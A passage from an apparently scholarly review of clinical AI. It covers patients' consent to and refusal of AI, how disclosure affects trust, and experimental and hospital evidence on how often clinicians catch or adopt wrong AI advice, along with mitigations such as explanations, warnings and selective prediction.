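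The reply therefore gives hospitals a good reason to disclose, at least for tools whose output patients can check or take elsewhere. It does not weaken Spector-Bagdady and London's conclusion, because patients' questions cannot replace testing and the answers depend on it. It also does not remove Hatherley's worry about what institutions will do with the disclosure afterwards. Lawmakers could address that worry without giving up disclosure by providing that notifying a patient is never a defence for using a poor tool.

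### A right to refuse AI

The argument from rights, which Hatherley rejects, goes back to a 2020 article by the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who argued that patients should be able to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They gave three reasons: the physician's role in helping patients form preferences and act on them, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and patients' rational concerns about how AI in health care will affect society.

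Hatherley distinguishes a weak version of the right, which lets patients refuse diagnosis or planning that an AI system performs entirely by itself, from a strong version, which lets them refuse any diagnosis or planning that involves AI. The prostate patient would need the strong version because his doctor made the recommendation with the software's help.

The third ground has drawn the most criticism. Ploug and Holm consider a concern rational if the patient can give a consistent account of how society might end up in an undesirable state, and if that account fits scientific evidence and the reasonable judgment of informed people. Their examples include AI systems that outperform physicians, a monopoly over AI diagnosis, and AI that takes control of key institutions. Hatherley objects that this test accepts far too many concerns. Patients have long had rational concerns about managed care,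 in which insurers control which treatments people receive, but they have no right to opt out of it.

A critic who replied in the same journal accepts the right but rejects this ground for it, because deciding whose concerns are rational would mean judging each patient's ideology or religion. The critic would base the right on social pluralism or individual autonomy instead, and would limit it where honouring it would cost too much, deprive other patients of adequate care, or require the physician to cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment.

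Dropping the rationality test brings the right to refuse AI closer to existing law on refusing treatment. Doctors do not ask whether a Jehovah's Witness has good reasons for declining blood. But declining blood asks doctors to withhold a treatment, while refusing AI often requires somebody to do extra work, such as reading a scan unaided, which is why the critic's limits on cost matter so much.

Hatherley notes that a hospital offering each test with and without machine learning would have to run parallel systems, using money and staff that other patients need. A patient who refuses AI may wait longer or travel further, and will get a less accurate result if the AI version is better. As hospitals rely more on AI, the human-only service will probably become more expensive per patient, so a right to refuse AI that is limited by cost would shrink as AI became harder to avoid. Ploug and Holm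 suggest that the right could then become a right to demand less use of AI, which Hatherley thinks severely weakens the case for it.

A patient's refusal is much easier to honour where clinicians can still work without the AI. If a patient does not want software to record a visit, the doctor can type the notes. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* reports that some respondents opposed such recording under any circumstances, and it treats a meaningful opportunity to refuse as a required safeguard. Holm (2024) lists "human only" care among the rights that patients may need. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* presents a later proposal by Ploug, Holm and others that includes rights to give or withdraw consent.

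Even an unlimited right to refuse an AI tool would protect only the patients who refused. Everyone else would still get the same tool with the same error rate.

### What happened to consent at NYU Langone

Fuller disclosure can change what patients agree to. Lawrence and colleagues studied consent at NYU Langone Health in New York, where clinicians were trying out ambient documentation, software that records a visit and drafts the clinician's note. Given basic information, 84 of 103 patients (81.6 percent) consented. When the description also covered the AI features, data storage and the involvement of companies, 57 (55.3 percent) consented.

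The quarter of patients who declined once they knew more were refusing to let software record a conversation, not refusing AI treatment. Patients' objections were mostly about where the recording would go. Sixty-one of the 103 did not want the software's vendor to have their data, and 101 rated who had access to the recordings as important or very important to their decision.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. The researchers recruited the patients through a commercial survey platform, and some of the questions were about hypothetical situations. All the patients spoke English and most were graduates. The fuller description added several facts together, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from data storage alone, and Lawrence and colleagues say they cannot identify causes. The patients were less comfortable with AI helping in treatment plans (42.7 percent) or diagnosis (30.1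 percent) than with AI writing routine notes (63.1 percent). A similar study of diagnostic AI might therefore start from a lower rate of consent, but how far that rate would then drop is unknown.

Lawrence and colleagues also cite an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, where staff used standard notices, such as signs or a spoken explanation, and fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused ambient documentation. The low rate may mean that patients are content, or that they find it awkward to refuse. One of the New York physicians asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Some of the New York clinicians also used the tool selectively, relying on a gut feeling about which patients would dislike it.

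Patients who agree to be recorded may withhold information their clinician needs. About 35 percent of the New York patients said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if the software was listening, and 51.5 percent said the same about illicit activity. If a patient consents to the recording and then leaves out her drug use because of it, her next prescription could be more dangerous even though her consent was valid.

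These patients' answers to one question offer some reassurance about Hatherley's buffer. Asked who was responsible for medical errors linked to the software, 64.1 percent named the physician, 24.3 percent the vendor and 10.7 percent the hospital. Most did not think that their agreement had moved the blame to them, although a hospital's lawyers might argue that it had.

### How disclosure affects trust and choice

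Two randomised experiments published in 2025 suggest that people's aversion to algorithms extends to the doctors who use them. Hatherley had argued in 2024 that nobody had shown this.

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, described the same doctor to 1,762 US adults and varied only what the description said about AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's intention to seek the doctor's help averaged 0.63 when the description ruled out AI, 0.50 when it did not mention AI, 0.34 when the doctor used AI moderately and 0.30 when the doctor used it extensively. The description gave ChatGPT as its example of AI and mentioned no benefits, so people may have pictured a doctor typing their symptoms into a consumer chatbot. They might react more mildly to a tested medical device.

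Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, found smaller effects with fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Their 1,276 participants rated their willingness to make an appointment at 3.61 out of 5 when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.32 when it said the doctor used AI for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. They also rated the doctor who used AI for administration as less competent and less trustworthy than the doctor whose advertisement did not mention AI. Since administrative software poses little direct risk of a wrong diagnosis, some of this seems to be a reaction to the mention of AI itself. Telling patients only that AI is used could therefore drive them away from good tools as readily as from bad ones, and it gives doctors a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

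Disclosure does not always have this effect. In the study of AI-drafted messages, satisfaction stayed high after patients learned that AI had helped. People also distinguish more between AI systems when they get more specific information. In Bracic and colleagues' experiment, people were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit when the AI performed better than a specialist than when it performed worse than a general practitioner. FDA approval added 11.1 points, and certification by the local hospital added 7.8. Zhu and colleagues found that information about performance, regulatory approval, clinician oversight and the benefit over usual care each made acceptance 13.3 to 17.9 percent more likely. How the developer managed safety problems had less influence on acceptance, though it may greatly affect patients' safety.

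So people can use good information about an AI system when they have it. But these choices were hypothetical, and the researchers supplied the facts. Bracic and colleagues observe that patients in real clinics rarely receive information about an AI system's performance, training data or governance.

Patients can usually see whether a clinician is involved, and they value this highly. In the same experiment, having a clinician present raised the chance of choosing a visit by 18.4 points, more than any form of certification and about as much as AI that matched a general practitioner. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, tested how the clinician's use of AI affects trust. They ran two experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 people who imagined themselves as patients at an eye clinic. In the first, people trusted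 a decision less when the AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features of the image (5.00 against 5.37 out of 7), though they were not significantly less willing to follow the advice. In the second, this gap in trust appeared when the physician looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the physician assessed the images first. Participants said they worried that wrong AI output would bias the physician's judgment.

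## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice

Researchers can measure whether wrong AI output biases doctors, as the people in Germany worried it would. They give clinicians a set of cases with AI suggestions, some of them wrong, and count how often the clinicians follow the wrong ones. Clinicians nearly always do worse when the advice is wrong. It is less clear how many of their mistakes the AI causes, because they also misjudge hard cases without AI.

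### Wrong scores on mammograms

The early benchmark is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in detail in *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

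| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread over half of the mammograms.

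These percentages compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread without AI advice. Sánchez adds that the readings affected no patients, and that an AI system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use.

In a later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Thirty readings are too few to show that false AI findings don't influence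 experts, and Dratsch's results suggest that they do.

Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, credited either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to defer to advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person.

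### Cancers that the AI missed

When the AI flags nothing, the clinician has no false finding to disagree with. Sánchez also reports an eye-tracking study of this situation, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it.

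The readers did much better on the same cancers without the AI, so most of that drop probably consists of induced errors, which are cases that a clinician would have judged correctly alone but judged wrongly after seeing the AI's advice. The result fits the earlier experiment on electronic prescribing, in which people with alerts overlooked more of the unflagged errors than people without alerts. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

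### Physicians with training in AI

Learning how AI systems fail might help clinicians resist bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

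Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written cases) and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in then scored the answers.

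The physicians were not required to look at the AI's answers. Those offered sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. It therefore can't show how much the course helped, if at all, only that physicians who had taken it were still vulnerable to wrong AI advice.

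### How the AI's error rate affects accuracy

In both of these experiments the researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong. A hospital would want to know what happens at its own system's error rate, and a simple formula gives an estimate:

accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy under right advice + e × accuracy under wrong advice

Here e is the AI's error rate, the share of cases in which its advice is wrong. If the AI were wrong 5 percent of the time, the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment would have an accuracy of 0.95 × 82.3 + 0.05 × 45.5, or about 80.5 percent. At the experiment's error rate of 30 percent, their accuracy would be about 71.3 percent. For the least experienced radiologists, the figures would be 76.7 and 61.7 percent.

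The formula can also be used to estimate the score on cases with wrong advice from the overall score. In the Pakistani trial, the physicians with flawed recommendations received wrong advice on three of six vignettes, so e was 50 percent, and they scored 73.3 percent overall. If they matched the other group's 84.9 percent on the three vignettes with sound advice, they must have scored about 61.7 percent on the three with errors. That is some 23 points lower, about twice the drop in the average.

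Rare AI errors barely lower radiologists' average accuracy. At an error rate of 5 percent, the most experienced radiologists would be less than two percentage points below their accuracy with perfect advice. But out of 1,000 patients, the AI would give wrong advice on 50, and the radiologists would misread about 27 of those. Override is supposed to protect those 50 patients, so a hospital that tracks only overall accuracy learns very little about whether override works.

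### Why planted errors may mislead

The formula assumes that clinicians catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are, which is doubtful. Errors were common in these experiments. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of the suggestions wrong, and in the Pakistani trial half the suggestions shown to one group were wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, made 12 of 90 chest X-ray results wrong, which is still 13 percent.

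Clinicians may catch fewer errors in practice than in the laboratory, where seeing the software make several obvious mistakes in an hour gives them a reason to start checking it. Radiologists whose software has been right for weeks have no such reason. If the most experienced radiologists rated only 30 percent of mammograms correctly under wrong advice, instead of 45.5 percent, the effect would be hard to notice. At an error rate of 5 percent, 50 of every 1,000 patients would get wrong advice, and the radiologists would misread the mammograms of 35 of them, up from 27, but their overall accuracy would fall only from 80.5 to 79.7 percent.

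Other differences between experiments and practice suggest that experiments overstate how much wrong AI advice worsens clinicians' decisions. A radiologist may take more care when a real patient could be harmed. Researchers can also plant errors in easy cases that a clinician working alone would have judged correctly, whereas real systems may fail mostly on cases that clinicians also find hard. Wrong advice does less harm in those cases because the clinician is more likely to have been wrong without it.

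Test sets also contain far more disease than ordinary practice. To study how high prevalence affects radiologists, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, standard reading found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. When an AI flags nothing, a radiologist who expects cancer in half the images may well be more suspicious than one who expects it in 1 in 200.

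Because these effects change the error rate in different directions, nobody can convert a laboratory rate into a rate for a clinic. Dratsch's experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even experienced radiologists, but it did not measure how often this happens in routine screening.

### How many of the errors the AI causes

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to check this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some, chosen at random.

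When the AI assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who could not see it. On these figures, about two-thirds of what looks like deference to the AI would have happened without it. The difference was not statistically significant, so the true effect could be zero or much larger than 17 percentage points.

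The assistant also helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with it and 62.3 percent without it. However, the doctors working without it were not allowed to look anything up, so the comparison overstates the AI's benefit over normal practice. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

The best evidence against the pessimistic reading of Dratsch is a lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the researchers' AI system, four weeks apart, which produced 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. Accuracy was 83.2 percent without AI and 91.7 percent with it, and all eight pathologists improved.

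The AI's answer was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses. In 93 of these 120, or 77.5 percent, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer. But in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 were induced errors. By comparison, 477 diagnoses that had been wrong without the AI were right with it.

The 12 induced errors are a small share of the 5,264 diagnoses, but most of those diagnoses could not have become induced errors, because that requires the AI to be wrong on a case that the pathologist would have got right. The AI was wrong in 120 diagnoses. The pathologists had been right on their own in at most 39 of these, made up of the 12 induced errors and the 27 cases in which they did not end up with the AI's answer. They therefore gave up 12 of at most 39 right answers, or at least three in ten.

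That estimate is uncertain for two reasons. The 120 diagnoses come from only 15 cases, because all eight pathologists read every case. Pathologists also sometimes give a different diagnosis when they read the same slide again. Another 20 diagnoses went from right to wrong without the pathologist adopting an AI error, so chance may explain some of the 12 in which the pathologist did adopt one.

Nonetheless, a study of skin disease found a similar rate. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these (35 percent) the physician switched to a wrong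 answer. Chance inconsistency is a less likely explanation here because the first and second answers were not separated by several weeks.

Wrong advice can also worsen clinicians' judgments more than good advice improves them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The AI, a real system, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum needed for a common genetic test.

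In 38 of 560 assisted assessments (7 percent), an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the cutoff moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues call this automation bias in its purest form, and the rate is close to the 6 to 11 percent that an older review found in other specialties. The AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one in 29 assessments, so by this measure it did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentage on average.

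| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, lung pathology | 2.3% of 5,264 diagnoses | 477 | 32, of which 12 followed an AI error |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin disease | About 1 in 8 questions | 110 of 736 answers | 23 of 736 answers |
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | Substantial errors on about half of the images | 29 of 560 assessments | 38 of 560 assessments |

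The balance gets worse as the AI gets less accurate, as the formula predicts. Three studies of different tasks cannot prove this pattern, but they suggest why people who cite the lung trial and people who cite Dratsch can both be right about their own evidence.

The formula can also estimate the AI error rate above which clinicians would be more accurate without the AI. In the lung trial, the pathologists were right about 93 percent of the time when the AI was right and 21.7 percent of the time when it was wrong. Their assisted accuracy would fall to the unaided 83.2 percent if the AI were wrong in about 14 percent of cases. This figure is rough because a worse AI would presumably make mistakes on easier cases too, and the pathologists would catch more of those.

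### Time pressure and confidence

Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. There were 19 induced errors with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown seemed to make the errors larger. The experts' estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. With so few errors, a difference in frequency could easily have gone undetected. A countdown also poorly imitates a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

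The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own when they chose a final figure. Those with more professional experience relied on it less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, which is a concern because the AI also made the experts more confident overall.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared experienced and inexperienced clinicians using diagnostic software. They were right 62.5 percent of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 percent when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not depend on whether the software was right. A clinician who overrides the AI only when feeling unsure will therefore miss many of its errors.

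### Explanations and citations

The most common proposal for helping clinicians catch wrong AI advice is to have the software provide explanations, so that clinicians can spot bad reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised vignette study in 2023. According to *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and standard explanations did not prevent the harm. Sánchez suggests this is because many explanations are approximations that a second program computes after the prediction, and they do not reproduce how the model reached it. A persuasive explanation can therefore raise a clinician's trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one.

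Language models can give explanations in ordinary prose, which might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The output was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis. Each radiologist assessed 20 published cases.

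Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gain was 5.0 points with the single diagnosis and 2.5 points with the ranked list, and neither was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give only weak support to their conclusion that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent of the time with the single diagnosis. If the reasoning had exposed errors, radiologists should have followed the AI less often when they saw it.

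Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave a single diagnosis. The step-by-step format still did better after statistical adjustment for this difference. But it had no significant advantage when the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

The ranked list produced a more worrying result. When the top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed that diagnosis 80 percent of the time. Doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses so that they do not fix on one too early, and a list of five seems well suited to that, but it may also have looked as though somebody had already weighed the alternatives.

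Doctors can read a cited source, so citations might seem safer than explanations. In Chanda and colleagues' study, a skin-disease system searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports and linked each answer to the sources it found. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer before making their final choice.

Physicians who had been right kept their answer when the AI was wrong in 23 of 25 cases (92 percent) if no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8 percent) if at least one source seemed to.

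Physicians had good reason to trust advice that came with an apparently supportive citation, because the system was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where a majority of raters found a supporting source and on 65.8 percent of the others. Such a citation also made physicians who had been wrong much more likely to accept correct advice (76.9 percent compared with 34 percent). The danger comes from the few cases where a source appears to support a wrong answer.

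However, the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician who was already wavering may have been more inclined to see the sources as supportive, in which case the citation did not cause the change of mind. The two groups are also very small, with 25 and 23 cases.

### Warnings

Telling people that the software makes mistakes would take much less work than redesigning it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people adopted less of an AI system's bias when they received such a warning. In the experiment, 175 university students imagined that they were clinicians and sorted tissue samples for an invented disease by the proportion of dark and light cells. Different groups were told that the AI was 20 percent wrong, told that it was 80 percent correct, or given no information about it.

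The two framings describe the same system, so using the one that mentions errors requires no change to the system itself. But the students had an average age of 18 and no medical knowledge. The physicians in Pakistan had spent part of a 20-hour course learning to evaluate AI output critically, and bad advice still misled them. Clinicians also can't use a general warning to work out which of the day's cases to doubt.

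### Withholding doubtful predictions

If clinicians cannot reliably reject wrong advice, software could withhold it. In selective prediction, the system hides a prediction that is uncertain or likely to be wrong, and the clinician decides alone. Designers have usually tested this in simulations, which assume that clinicians who are shown no prediction will behave as if they had no AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of the three. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so clinicians made three decisions for each patient.

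Each clinician saw three cases without AI, then six with AI, three of which included a prediction likely to do harm. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the software hid the harmful ones and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

| For the conditions with harmful predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
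| Patients treated unnecessarily, among those without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated, among those with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Overall accuracy was still seven percentage points lower than without AI, though that difference was not statistically significant. The increase in missed treatment was significant, and Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

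One possible explanation is that when the AI did not list pneumonia, clinicians took this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the software might or might not have classified the condition as present. Another is that the conditions still on display came to mind more easily.

A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers decided which predictions to hide using the patients' known diagnoses, which no hospital has when a patient arrives. As a result, the software hid every wrong prediction and only a few right ones.

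The effects also varied between clinicians. Seeing the wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. The 78 clinicians who had used decision support before regained all their lost accuracy when the software hid its bad predictions, and they missed only slightly more treatments than without AI. These comparisons were exploratory. The clinicians with previous experience were also older and more likely to be physicians, so familiarity with such software may not explain their results.

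### Accuracy cues

Software can also display doubtful advice with a label indicating how far to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician assessed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The design resembled that of the earlier Pakistani trial, but this time both groups received the flawed recommendations.

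One group also received two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set realistic expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for each case, shown with a red, amber or green traffic light. The researchers produced this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

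This is one of the more encouraging results, because the cue directs a physician's attention to particular cases and leaves the advice in view. If the true benefit is near 7.6 points, it would offset roughly half of the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and are not strictly comparable. The interval also includes benefits too small to matter. Because the physicians received both cues together, the trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

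The traffic light depends on other models detecting the error. That may be fairly easy when a researcher has altered a sound recommendation. But when the error is a model's own, other models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistake, and the light could be green next to a wrong diagnosis. A physician who has learned to rely on the light would have less reason to check that diagnosis than one who had never seen the light.

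## What limits clinician override in daily hospital work

In the experiments, researchers knew which advice was wrong. Hospital records usually show only whether the clinician agreed with the software, and agreement can mean that both were right or that the clinician accepted a mistake. Two large studies of radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs give a fair idea of how often clinicians override AI in practice, but it is harder to tell how often they should.

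### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The scans were read by 389 radiologists at eight sites of an academic health system. Between 2019 and 2022 the sites introduced software that checks each scan for a clot. If the software detects one, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. Otherwise it displays a grey mark.

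Radiologists agreed with 97 percent of the software's all-clears and 84 percent of its flags. They rejected 30 percent of the flags in the first year and 12 percent by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Each radiologist read an average of 5.3 of these scans per month before the software arrived and 10.4 afterwards.

The study does not establish that radiologists stopped checking because they were overworked. A rate of 10.4 scans a month is one every three days, and the study did not count the other images these radiologists read, so it is unclear whether they were busier overall. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that staffing changes could explain the rise. The time from a doctor's order to a diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours, but most of that was presumably waiting, since the typical radiologist finalised a report in about nine minutes. The total time is therefore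 a poor measure of how carefully anyone looked.

Rejections could have fallen for several reasons. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that many of the flags they doubted were right. They may have checked flags less carefully, which would be automation bias. The software may have made fewer mistaken flags, although its core functions stayed the same while the developer improved the interface. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also suggest that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the software to avoid missed clots and lawsuits.

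Learning seems slow at these volumes. The software flagged about one scan in ten, so the average radiologist saw about one flag a month. Radiologists could also have learned from colleagues, but a dozen flags a year is little personal experience to base greater trust on.

A hospital could separate these explanations by asking independent experts to read a sample of flagged scans from each year, without seeing the software's output or the original report. Suppose 14 of every 100 flags are false, and in the first year radiologists reject 12 false flags and 18 real clots, a rejection rate of 30 percent. If they then get better at recognising real clots, they might reject the same 12 false flags and no real clots. If they check less, they might reject 5 false flags and 7 real clots. The rejection rate falls to 12 percent in both cases, but checking less raises the number of patients wrongly diagnosed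 with a clot from 2 to 9. If the software has improved, the experts will find that fewer of the flags are false.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had no such review and instead looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. If a radiologist had rejected the software's flag on the first scan, the radiologist and the software both found a clot on the second scan in 30.8 percent of cases, and neither found one in 65.4 percent. Those percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 patients. A clot can also form or dissolve within a month, so the second scan can't show whether the radiologist or the software was right about the first.

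Death rates stayed roughly the same after the software arrived, but this is only mildly reassuring because the fall in rejections affected just 18 percent or so of flags, or about 2 percent of all scans. The overall death rate might barely change even if many of those decisions were wrong.

Some radiologists may reject an AI's flags because they have examined its evidence, and others because they ignore it, so a high rejection rate does not always mean careful checking. The researchers recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's image before signing a report. Those who did so for about a quarter of flags agreed with the software 91 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for both those who rarely did so (8 percent of flags) and those who did so most (45 percent).

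### When experts checked the disagreements

*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a Northwell Health study of 32,501 scans from 18 months of routine care, which compared radiologists' findings with those of software made by the company Aidoc. Their findings matched on 97.8 percent of scans. When they differed, specialists in chest imaging reviewed the disagreement and sided with the original radiologist 88.7 percent of the time. Radiologists found the 15 percent of confirmed clots that the software missed.

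The published percentages allow a rough count of what override achieved:

| Type of disagreement | Scans | Reviewers agreed with the radiologist | Reviewers agreed with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software gave an all-clear, radiologist diagnosed a clot | About 540 | About 485 | About 55 |
| Software flagged a clot, radiologist rejected it | About 175 | About 150 | About 25 |

On these estimates, radiologists corrected the software about 635 times and wrongly overruled it about 80 times. That is a good record, and most of the corrections were of missed clots, which produce no alert. The British breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment did far worse on cancers that the AI had missed. One likely reason for the difference is that most women who attend breast screening have no symptoms, whereas a lung scan is ordered because someone already suspects a clot, so the radiologist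 has reason to look for one whatever the software shows.

The other health system's figures are similar. Its radiologists diagnosed a clot in 1.6 percent of scans even though the software had found none. These cases made up about 15 percent of all the clots they diagnosed while using the software.

Reviewing disagreements cannot reveal errors that the software induces, though, because a radiologist who accepts a wrong output agrees with the software. Iversen quotes a Northwell professor as saying that radiologists informed by AI had a sensitivity of 99.2 percent. That calculation would not include a clot that both the radiologist and the software missed. Northwell had roughly 29,000 scans on which both found nothing. If one in 200 of those contained a clot, the radiologists would have missed about 146 more, and their sensitivity would be about 95 percent. To estimate how many clots were missed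 this way, a hospital would have to re-read a random sample of the scans on which the radiologist and the software agreed.

### When doctors' disagreement adds little

Clinicians are not always better judges than the software. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) studied a system that identifies hospital patients at high risk of dying and prompts doctors to discuss the goals of their care. Doctors responded to 1,830 alerts over four years and disagreed with 15.7 percent of them. They disagreed more often when patients were younger or less severely ill.

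The researchers compared two ways of reducing the number of alerts. The first kept only alerts that a doctor had agreed with. The second ignored the doctors' opinions and raised the predicted risk needed for an alert from 25 to 50 percent. Both scored about 0.55 to 0.57 on a measure of how well they separated patients who died within 30 days from those who survived, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The first method identified more of the patients who died, but it also labelled more survivors as high risk.

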